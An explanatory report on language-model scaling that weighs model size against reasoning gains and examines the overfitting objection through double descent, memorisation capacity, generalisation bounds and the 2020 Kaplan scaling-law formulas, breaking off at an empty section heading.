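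GPT-4.5 makes it possible to compare the gain from a bigger model with the gain from reasoning. On the capability index, GPT-4o scored 127, GPT-4.5 scored 137, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. This would be expected if OpenAI had made o3 by training GPT-4o further, and AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes OpenAI's reasoning models as base models modified in this way. So the larger model gained 10 points over GPT-4o, while reasoning added 22 with hardly any change in loss. The comparison is crude because GPT-4.5 also had different training data and o3 used far more computation for each answer.

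By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt had counted several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, and had seen no very large jump from any of them. Progress on METR's tasks was faster than in earlier years, but not by much.

Ord used charts from OpenAI and others to examine where the gains of reasoning models came from. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers without making them longer, or it can teach the model to make good use of a longer chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Both happened, but in the first reasoning models most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

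He also compared the gains from using more computation for answering and for reinforcement learning. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, giving OpenAI's o1 100 times as much computation for its answers raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, an increase from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning.

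Longer reasoning can therefore partly substitute for a larger model. Ord cites two estimates that a thousandfold increase in computation at the time of use helps about as much as a hundredfold increase in training computation. A smaller model also needs less computation per token. If a model with N parameters uses all of them, it needs about 2N operations per token, so a model with 200 billion parameters can write nine times as many tokens as one with 1.8 trillion for the same computation. But users pay for long reasoning each time they use it, whereas the developer pays to train a larger model only once.

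In October 2025 Ord expected progress from extra computation to slow down. Reinforcement learning had produced large gains for little computation because companies had started from almost nothing, and they would soon be using as much computation for it as for pretraining. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis from early that year, likewise predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the slowdown had not happened. METR's horizon was still growing about tenfold a year, and pretraining had started to improve faster.

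### Did size matter again in 2026?

OpenAI's loss figures began falling much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats per year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 nats per year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, puts it between four and ten.

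Pachocki, who published the figures, connects them to a threshold. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 nats, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics", according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. This would be a threshold in loss rather than size, like the one Du and colleagues found on exam questions, but the evidence for it is much weaker. A single model with new abilities does not show that models with slightly higher losses lacked them, and the mathematical results also depended on reasoning.

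The graph's horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have preferred training computation, and a test of size would need parameter counts. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a plausible explanation with several causes. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research on better methods continued. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply that research and the unused computing power in quick succession. Larger models may have contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

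Measured ability also did not jump when loss suddenly fell. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor a similar one from METR shows a break at that time. Three METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional tokens when answering, as well as in how well they predict text. The balance between these two skills has shifted from one OpenAI model to the next, so ability could rise steadily while loss fell in bursts.

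A more direct case for size comes from Anthropic's Mythos models, a larger family than its previous flagship, Opus. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redraws a METR graph of the abilities of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and argues that the points fit a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had rejected a jump as the whole explanation, but dprkay combines it with faster growth. The argument is suggestive at best, because the graph did not name the unreleased models, so dprkay had to guess which one was a Mythos model, and because Mythos may have differed from Opus in much more than size.

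In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) tried to separate the effect of pretraining from everything else in models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ability rose an estimated 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). On this estimate, about half of recent progress would have happened without any improvement in loss. The other half includes the effects of size, more text, better text and better training methods.

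### Small models that learn from large ones

Someone who thinks size matters can reply that small models owe much of their ability to large ones. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. They can train the student on text the teacher writes, or train it to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The second method gives the student more information. After "the kettle is on the", ordinary text supplies only one next word, such as "stove". The teacher's probabilities might also show that "hob" was nearly as likely and "ceiling" was not.

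Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog makes the same guess about GPT-4o and names GPT-4 as the larger model. If they are right, the fact that the leading models shrank is weak evidence that size is unimportant. A company might need a very large model to reach a new level of ability, and only afterwards be able to fit most of that ability into a small one.

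This is a good reply for GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that there is a fixed threshold. The largest Llama model at the time had 405 billion parameters, less than a quarter of Erdil's figure for GPT-4. Even if Llama 3.3 learned from that model, the Llama family had produced a model that beat GPT-4 without including one as large as GPT-4. Text written by GPT-4 may have been in Meta's training data, which would weaken this point. InstructGPT's advantage came mainly from human examples and rankings, and reasoning models improve by practising on problems. Smaller models can also help train larger ones, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 partly on data generated by smaller models.

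Size may still limit how far a model can reason. Erdil expected larger models to gain more from reasoning at length, because small ones might lose track over long texts or miss patterns needed for hard problems. The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which larger models lasted more turns before making a mistake, is consistent with this. If so, a larger model would help most on long and difficult jobs, and a user with short, routine ones might never notice the difference.

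## Why would a model with too little data per parameter be expected to overfit, and where does the argument fail?

According to the overfitting objection, extra parameters stop helping a model predict new text once developers add them much faster than they add training text. The argument comes from classical statistics, where it is sound.

### A curve through every point

Suppose a plant is 10 centimetres tall after one week and grows exactly 10 centimetres a week. Somebody measures it each week for four weeks, alternately one centimetre too high and one too low, and gets 11, 19, 31 and 39. The best-fitting straight line, which has two coefficients, misses every point slightly and predicts 49 centimetres for week five, one short of the true height. A cubic polynomial, $y = a + bx + cx^2 + dx^3$, has four coefficients, enough to pass exactly through all four points. Its training error is zero,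 but because it fits the measurement errors as well as the growth, it predicts that the plant will shrink to 35 centimetres in week five, 15 short of the true height.

Statisticians split the expected error on new data into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the error that comes from a model being too simple for the pattern. A straight line would have this error if the plant's growth slowed down. Variance is how much the predictions would change with a fresh set of measurements. If the measurement errors had gone the other way, the line would have predicted 51 centimetres instead of 49, and the cubic 65 instead of 35. Adding coefficients reduces bias but increases variance, so the error on new data first falls and then rises, in a U shape. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*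 (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's conclusion that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

GPT-3 looks alarming by this standard. It had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. About a fifth of those tokens were repeats, which leaves roughly 1.4 unique tokens per parameter. The smallest model in the series had 2,400 tokens per parameter. For a while, developers let the ratio fall further. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.1 per parameter. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens, or 0.5 per parameter.

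As a rule of thumb, when k parameters are fitted to n examples, the loss on new data exceeds the best the model could reach by about k/(2n) nats. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) reaches the same estimate for language models, but by a shortcut that the paper itself calls mathematically invalid. For GPT-3, the excess would be 0.29 nats. The table adds the excess to the loss that Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts for unlimited text, with the training text fixed at 300 billion tokens.

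| Parameters | Loss with unlimited text | Excess (k/2n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.33 | 0.00 | 2.33 |
| 13 billion | 1.96 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 175 billion | 1.60 | 0.29 | 1.90 |
| 530 billion | 1.47 | 0.88 | 2.36 |
| 1.75 trillion | 1.35 | 2.92 | 4.26 |

By this calculation, the best size for a model trained on 300 billion tokens is about 78 billion parameters, so GPT-3 was already too large. A model with 530 billion parameters would predict no better than one with 1.3 billion. If that were right, a model ten times larger than GPT-3, trained on the same amount of text, would have predicted much worse.

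The rule is reliable only when examples far outnumber parameters, which is hardly true here. The classical argument behind it also assumes that every parameter adds to what the model can fit, that training continues until the model fits its data as closely as it can, and that nothing in training favours simple solutions.

### Past the point of exact fit

The plant example stops at four coefficients for four points. Belkin and colleagues also tested models with more coefficients than data points. They trained a simple kind of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of coefficients. The error on new images followed the classical U and peaked at 10,000 coefficients, where the network had just enough coefficients to fit every training image exactly and its predictions on new images were worthless. With more coefficients, the error fell again and ended up lower than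 at the bottom of the U. They called this pattern double descent.

Neural networks are not the only models that behave this way. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that double descent also occurs in linear models and that researchers had described it decades earlier. Linear regression makes the cause easy to see. Take 100 noisy examples with random inputs, all equally important, and p coefficients. If many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, choose the one with the smallest sum of squares. On average, noise in the n = 100 examples then adds an error of

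$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} \ \text{ for } p < n-1, \qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1} \ \text{ for } p > n+1,$$

as a multiple of the variance of the noise.

| Coefficients | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With 100 coefficients, only one set fits the data exactly, and it usually has very large positive and negative values because it has to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 coefficients, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the one with the smallest values spreads the noise across many coefficients, so the noise affects each one only slightly. The calculation shows that an exact fit need not be harmful, but it leaves out bias, so it does not guarantee that the largest model is best overall.

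In linear regression, ordinary training finds the solution with the smallest coefficients overall, even without an explicit instruction to keep them small. Lavie and colleagues explain that this happens when gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps, starts from zero. When they fitted polynomials this way, the low-degree terms explained most of the data and the high-degree terms fitted only the noise. Once there were far more coefficients than data points, the exact number of coefficients made little difference. Belkin and colleagues give a similar example with ten data points. When they combined 4,000 random functions instead of 40, their measure of the coefficients' overall size fell from about 695 to 159, and the curve through the points became smoother.

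The evidence that deep networks tend toward simple solutions is stronger from experiments than from theory. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimated how many parameters image networks effectively used when they classified new images. Once the networks were large enough to fit their training data exactly, this number fell as they grew further. Parameter count can therefore be a poor guide to how complicated a trained model is.

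Transformers show double descent too. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained translation models of different widths for 80,000 steps on small sets of sentences, without dropout. As the models grew, the loss on new sentences fell, rose and fell again. Some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the larger set moved the peak in loss to their size. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* points out that the second fall in these graphs does not bring the loss below its first minimum. So the best translation model in the range tested was fairly small, as the overfitting objection predicts.

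But the peak depends on how long training lasts. Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. This number rises with training time as well as with parameters, so a huge model may have a low effective complexity if it is trained only briefly. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) reports that stopping training at the best moment greatly reduces double descent in translation transformers. The peak is also "much smaller and easy to miss" when no wrong labels are added to the training data, according to *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a post about the experiments on the blog Windows on Theory. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and similar methods may explain why scaling studies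 of language models generally show no double descent.

When training continues until the model fits its data, larger models can perform worse. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* trained small transformers to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Accuracy, averaged across different amounts of training data, fell as the networks were widened from 16 to 256 units. However, the experiment deliberately used large initial weights and weak weight decay to delay generalisation, so ordinary training would probably show a smaller drop.

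### Why a single pass is different

The translation models were trained on the same sentences many times. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. The training program scores the model's predictions on each new batch of text before the model learns from it. If the batch comes from the same source as the test text and contains no copies of earlier text, the training loss on that batch is a fair estimate of the test loss at that moment.

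A model that only memorised old batches would therefore do no better on the next one, and its training loss would stop falling. With repeated passes, memorisation would lower the training loss but leave the test loss unchanged or raise it. In a single pass, the two losses can't differ much.

*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that on two small sets of images, which the networks went through about 200 times, the training method with the highest training loss had the lowest test loss. But in language-model pretraining, whatever lowered the training loss also lowered the loss on text held out from training.

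GPT-3 was close to this situation. Its training used less than half of its largest source, a filtered collection of web pages, but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Brown and colleagues accepted "a small amount of overfitting" in return for better text. They found a gap between training and test loss, but it grew only slightly with model size and training time. They concluded that most of the gap arose because the test text was harder to predict. Overfitting should have made the gap much wider in the largest model than in the smallest.

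Megatron-Turing NLG is even harder to reconcile with the classical view. After its first billion training tokens, it had 530 parameters per token, so k/2n was 265 nats. Yet its loss on held-out text was 3.15 nats, compared with about 11 for guessing at random. By 270 billion tokens, the loss had fallen to 1.85. A model can evidently learn to predict new text far better than chance from far fewer tokens than it has parameters.

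Reusing data can also do little harm, at least at first. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) trained image networks on 50,000 pictures for 100 passes and compared them with identical networks trained for the same number of steps on 5 million different pictures, each seen once. Across 500 randomly chosen designs, the two versions' error on new pictures often differed by less than three percentage points. The comparison stopped once the networks that reused pictures made almost no errors on them, because after that only the networks seeing fresh pictures could keep improving. The networks were small and the pictures were computer-generated, so the result may not carry over to text, where developers have since tested repeated passes directly.

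Scarce text still has a cost in a single pass, because the model has less to learn from. A common formula for the loss after one pass, which Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, take as their starting point, is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where E is the irreducible loss and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. With β at 0.37, halving the text makes the last term 29 per cent larger. Strictly speaking, this counts as an overfitting penalty, even though training and test loss may be equal.

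In the classical rule, the error from limited data grows in proportion to the parameter count, so a large enough model must get worse. The last term of the fitted formula does not contain N, so under that formula a larger model never gets worse on the same text, though it may hardly get better. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) describes the result as a plateau, where the loss levels off however large the model becomes because text is the bottleneck. On this account, enlarging a model without adding text wastes money but does not make it worse. The formula summarizes experiments, though, and does not prove that this holds at every ratio of parameters to text.

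### How much text can a model store?

The classical argument treats parameters as room for memorising data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured that room in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can do better than guessing only by memorising them. The researchers counted how many bits each trained model saved when they used it to compress its training data.

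Models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore hold about 5,100 of the random sequences. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits did not hold memorised data.

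Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment using web text with duplicates removed. The test loss rose as the information in the training text approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the information exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to save space by learning patterns that many passages share. This is a plausible explanation of double descent, but the experiment shows only that the test loss starts to fall at about the point where the text exceeds the model's capacity.

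These figures make the overfitting objection to GPT-3 look more reasonable than it does in hindsight. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could store about 630 billion bits. Its loss of 1.73 nats is about 2.5 bits per token, so its 300 billion training tokens contained roughly 750 billion bits that it could not predict. The two numbers are close, and Morris and colleagues found the worst test loss when capacity and data were closely matched in this way. Megatron-Turing NLG could have stored 1.9 trillion bits, more than twice the information in its training text by the same measure. Either model might well have overfit seriously if developers had trained it on the same text until it learned as much of it as it could, but a single pass, or something close to it, ends long before that point.

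This estimate extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters to models thousands of times larger. Capacity also depends on what a model has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits for random labels. At 0.8 bits, GPT-3 could have stored less than a fifth of the information in its text. That would be consistent with the view in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* that GPT-3 had far too much data to fit exactly. In all these studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to parameters, but it remains uncertain how far GPT-3 was from the size at which overfitting becomes a danger.

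Many later models are far too small to memorize their training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. It can store about 29 billion bits, which is less than one bit for every 500 training tokens.

### Memorised passages

Language models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* cites a finding that about one per cent of the text large models write without a prompt is an exact copy, and adds that larger models seem to memorise more. This memorisation need not raise the test loss, so it is not enough to show overfitting. A model that has memorised somebody's telephone number predicts that number better and predicts almost everything else as before. Memorisation does harm only if it takes up capacity the model needs or makes its other predictions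 worse. Memorising some text, such as famous speeches and standard software licences, even lowers the test loss, because that text recurs in new documents.

A model can also reproduce a training passage exactly without having memorised it. For example, a model that has learned to add can complete a sum it has never seen. Morris and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether they continued it correctly. With very small training sets, the models could continue every passage correctly. With large ones, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the models had never seen. This result is an average over text without duplicates. A model trained on ordinary web pages may still memorise a private address that appears on many of them, which matters for privacy even if it has no visible effect on the loss.

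The same researchers also tested how well a model's loss on a passage could be used to tell whether the model had trained on it. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and little training text, the test scored 96 out of 100, where random guessing would score 50. With nine times as much text, the score fell to 55. Overfitting would make a model's loss lower on its training text than on new text, and this difference nearly disappeared as the amount of training text grew.

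### Guarantees that improve with size

Another way to test the objection is to use learning theory to prove an upper limit on the gap between training and test loss. The usual reasoning is that a model that fits in a short computer file cannot have memorised much, so if it predicts a long training text well, it must have found patterns that also hold in new text. Older limits were useless for language models because they counted each document as a single example, and a model can have hundreds of times more parameters than there are documents in its training data. To get any guarantee, researchers had to compress a model so severely that it no longer worked properly.

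Finzi and colleagues count tokens instead. They keep the preceding text fixed and ask how well the model would predict if someone drew the next token afresh. They also round each parameter to b bits, a procedure called quantisation, so the whole model takes up bN bits. The central quantity is the size of this file per training token,

$$C \approx \frac{N}{D}\, b \ln 2,$$

and the gap is at most

$$C \ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{the loss added by rounding},$$

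where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In their example, a model has 20 training tokens per parameter, three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. The gap is then at most about 1.8 nats. If the training loss is 2 nats, the test loss is guaranteed to be below about 3.8, well short of the 11 nats of random guessing.

This limit is still far above any gap that researchers observe. For GPT-3, at 1.7 tokens per parameter, the first term alone is about 13 nats, which is higher than the loss from random guessing. So the theorem does not explain why GPT-3 escaped serious overfitting, but such a high limit is not evidence that it overfitted either.

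Finzi and colleagues calculated the limit for Pythia models, using versions from partway through training, when each had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that fixed ratio, the limit became tighter as the models grew, because the loss varied less from token to token and rounding did less damage. The two largest terms in the limit did not shrink, since they depend only on the ratio and the number of bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not work properly after rounding.

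They then replaced the size of the file with an estimate of how much the model had learned. Suppose a model's loss on each new batch averages 2.5 nats over training and ends at 2.0. The model can have learned at most about 0.5 nats of information per token, however many parameters it has. In the Pythia models, this estimate of the total information learned grew with roughly the square root of the parameter count. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, had therefore learned about three times as much information, or a third as much per token. If this continues, the guaranteed upper limit on the gap will keep shrinking as models and datasets grow together.

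This is evidence against using parameter count as a measure of what a model has memorised. It is weaker as an explanation, because the projection to larger models relies on their loss continuing to follow a smooth power law, which is part of what needs explaining. The guarantee also covers only the next token after a passage from the training text, not entire new documents, where a user would notice overfitting.

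## What did the 2020 scaling-law study find about overfitting?

The classical rule and the guarantees from learning theory only put limits on overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues measured it in 2020 by training language models of many sizes on different amounts of the same text. They fitted a single formula to the results, which implies that a shortage of text reduces a large model's advantage over a smaller one but never eliminates it.

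### The experiment

The training text was WebText2, a collection of about 20 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. The researchers trained some models on all 22.9 billion tokens and others on fixed portions, the smallest about a thousandth of the whole. A standard training run had 250,000 updates of about half a million tokens each, enough to go through the full collection nearly six times and a small portion many more times. D in this study therefore means the number of unique tokens, and a model could be trained on each one many times, which is when overfitting is most likely.

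Dropout and early stopping reduced overfitting. When a model trained on a small portion of the text, its test loss usually matched that of a model trained on unrestricted text for a while, then diverged. Because of early stopping, the results show each model's best test loss, not what would have happened with further training.

To isolate the effect of the amount of training text, the researchers trained a network with about 700 million parameters on different amounts of it. With the smallest amount, the network had more than 30 parameters per token, while GPT-3 had fewer than one. So the study covered the high ratios of parameters to tokens that worry people about very large models, but only in much smaller models.

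### One formula for size and text

The formula is

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D},$$

with $\alpha_N = 0.076$, $\alpha_D = 0.103$, $N_c = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$ and $D_c = 1.8 \times 10^{13}$.

With unlimited text, the second term disappears and the loss is $(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$, the power law for model size. With a model of unlimited size, the first term disappears and the loss is $(D_c/D)^{\alpha_D}$, a power law for the amount of text. For a model of GPT-3's size and 300 billion tokens, these two limits are 1.57 and 1.52 nats. Raising each limit to the power $1/\alpha_D$, which is about 9.7, adding the results and raising the sum to the power $\alpha_D$ gives a loss of 1.66 nats. Because the power $1/\alpha_D$ is so high, the larger limit almost entirely determines the loss unless the two are close together, as they are here.

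Kaplan and colleagues chose this form on three principles. First, changing how text is split into tokens should only multiply the loss by a constant. The formula allows for that through $N_c$ and $D_c$, so those two numbers have no deeper meaning. Second, the formula should reduce to the law for model size when the amount of text is unlimited, and to the law for text when model size is unlimited.

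The third principle is that, for a given model with plenty of text, the excess loss should shrink in proportion to 1/D, so that doubling the text halves it. The researchers reasoned that overfitting comes from random variation in the training sample, and the variance of an average falls as 1/D. They also considered a more symmetrical formula in which the text term falls only as a small power of D. With a power of 0.103, doubling the text would shrink that term by just 7 per cent. They admitted that the theoretical support for 1/D was weak, and that they would not have been very confident in it without the good fit to their data.

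Bahri, Dyer and colleagues later gave some theoretical support for 1/D. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), they argued that it should hold whenever training settles smoothly towards a fixed result as the amount of text grows, and they found it in networks trained on standard datasets. They did not prove it for the kind of training that developers use, which updates the model on small batches of data. Their argument also covers only models that are small for their data. For larger models, they expect a slower decline that depends on what the data are like.

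The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) notes that the third principle makes N and D interact. In the simpler formula that Finzi and colleagues start from, a given shortage of text raises every model's loss by the same number of nats. In the 2020 formula, it raises the loss of larger models more. With 300 billion tokens, the shortage adds 0.03 nats at 17.5 billion parameters and 0.24 nats at 1.75 trillion. Researchers still disagree about which formula is right. *Skaling* (2026) adds such an interaction back into the simpler one.

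### How much text is enough?

Dividing the formula by its value for unlimited text gives the overfitting penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \left[1 + \left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D} - 1.$$

The overfitting penalty depends only on $N^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}/D$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the exponent is about 0.74. For the 700-million-parameter network, the penalty is 1.7 per cent with 22 billion tokens and 15 per cent with 1.4 billion.

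To turn this into a rule, Kaplan and colleagues had to decide how much overfitting to ignore. When they trained the same model twice from different random starting points, the losses differed by roughly 0.02, so a penalty of 2 per cent or less is hard to tell from luck. Setting the penalty to 0.02 and solving for D gives about $5{,}500 \times N^{0.738}$, which they rounded to

$$D \gtrsim 5{,}000 \times N^{0.74}.$$

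| Parameters | Tokens required | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 23 billion | 23 |
| 13 billion | 150 billion | 12 |
| 175 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 |
| 1 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 4 |

A model with eight times as many parameters needs $8^{0.74}$, or 4.7, times as much text, which the researchers round to five in their summary. A larger model needs more text in total but less per parameter, so a low number of tokens per parameter does not by itself indicate overfitting. This result was new in 2020, as Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that the text had to grow faster than the model.

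Overfitting increases gradually, with no sudden change at the rule's threshold. A tolerance of 1 per cent would require twice as much text, and a tolerance of 5 per cent about a third as much. A model trained on less text than the rule requires would overfit somewhat more, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much the extra parameters improve the model.

### GPT-3 by the formula

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, but the study's rule recommends about a trillion for a model of its size. The formula predicts that this shortfall raises the loss by 6.1 per cent, or 7.2 per cent if we count only the roughly 238 billion unique tokens. The classical rule of thumb gave an excess loss of 0.29 nats for the same model, about 18 per cent.

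The two approaches differ much more about what would happen to a larger model. The table keeps the text fixed at 300 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Loss with unlimited text | Penalty | Predicted loss | Fall in loss from doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 1.87 | 1.4% | 1.89 | 4.4% |
| 175 billion | 1.57 | 6.1% | 1.66 | 2.6% |
| 1.75 trillion | 1.31 | 19% | 1.56 | 0.8% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 1.52 | – |

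The penalty triples between the second row and the third, but the predicted loss still falls. A model ten times the size of GPT-3 would overfit badly by the study's definition but still predict new text better than GPT-3. The classical calculation gave that model 4.26 nats. When Kaplan and colleagues write that a model "begins to overfit", they mean that extra parameters have stopped helping much, not that the test loss rises.

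The researchers partly assumed this result. Because they stopped every run at its best point, they expected larger models always to do better than smaller ones, and they chose a formula in which the loss can only fall as N grows. If the true loss had started to rise, the only sign would have been a poor fit, but the formula fitted very well on all but the smallest portion of text. The researchers also saw no sign of the double-descent peak, which they attributed partly to early stopping.

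The formula describes a model trained until its test loss stops falling, and GPT-3 probably stopped training before that point. Kaplan and colleagues derived a lower bound on the number of updates a model can make before a shortage of text stops it from improving. For GPT-3, this bound is about 46,000 updates, assuming each uses a very large batch of text. GPT-3 made about 94,000 updates on smaller batches, equivalent to only about 17,000 large-batch updates by their conversion. They had little confidence in this conversion outside the range they had tested, but the result is consistent with the nearly constant gap between training and test loss that Brown and colleagues saw.

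GPT-3's actual loss was 1.73 nats, a little above the prediction of 1.66. Some of the difference may come from ending training early, and some from the text, which was not WebText2 alone. The prediction also depends on the choice of constants. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) points out that the 2020 study has two values for $\alpha_D$, 0.103 from the joint formula and 0.095 from the experiments on text alone. If we use the constants from the separate experiments throughout, GPT-3's penalty is 8 per cent and its predicted loss is 1.73, which matches the observed figure, though partly by luck. A tenfold larger model would have a lower predicted loss with either set of constants, and with those from the separate experiments it would reach 1.66.

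### Two laws that collide

The study's third law gives the lowest loss that a model can reach with a given amount of computation, measured in petaflop/s-days of $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations each. For each tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about five times as large and only about twice as much text. Later research found that more of the increase should go to text. OpenAI followed the original advice with GPT-3. The version with about 3 billion parameters took roughly as much computation to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters.

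Avoiding overfitting takes more text than that. By the 0.74 rule, a model five times as large needs more than three times as much text. As budgets grow, the recommended plan therefore falls further and further behind. At some point the compute law predicts a loss below anything that the plan's own text allows:

| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | Tokens in a single pass | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss by the data law |
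|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The last row is impossible, because no model can get more out of 830 billion tokens in one pass than the best possible model gets out of them in any number of passes. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two laws cross near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, at about $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because the lines cross at such a narrow angle that a slight change in either slope would move the crossing a long way. They described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, which OpenAI published the same year, used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the compute at the estimated crossing.

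"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" says that compute-efficient training seemed bound to run into overfitting "even if the training process never re-uses any data". This makes sense if overfitting means that the model has run short of things to learn, but it makes little sense under the classical meaning of the word.

Kaplan and colleagues offered two interpretations of the crossing. The more obvious is that at least one of the laws stops holding at or before that point. The other, which they called a conjecture, is that at that point a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in language, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

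Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) soon offered an explanation for the first reading in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, after finding the same conflict between the compute law and the data law in models of small images. Larger models learn more from each example the first time they see it, so their learning curves move closer to the data law. The compute law is steep because developers can keep gaining this efficiency by making models larger. Under the 2020 scaling-law study's formula for learning curves, the most compute-efficient plan always stops training at a loss about 10 per cent above the one the model would eventually reach. Once one pass through the data brings a model closer than that, there is little efficiency left to gain, and the compute law should bend and follow the data law. Henighan and colleagues presented this as a plausible hypothesis that they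 had not yet tested.

The conjecture about exhausted text is harder to believe. It treats the point where one training plan runs short of text as a property of language. The plan ran short because it added text so slowly, and a developer could add more. By the study's own data law, three trillion tokens would allow a loss of 1.32 nats, well below the supposed limit, and the joint formula gives even GPT-3 a loss of 1.66. In the conjecture's favour, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses constants from a later scaling law that include an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats. But DeepMind fitted that law to different text, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

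### A ceiling, not a threshold

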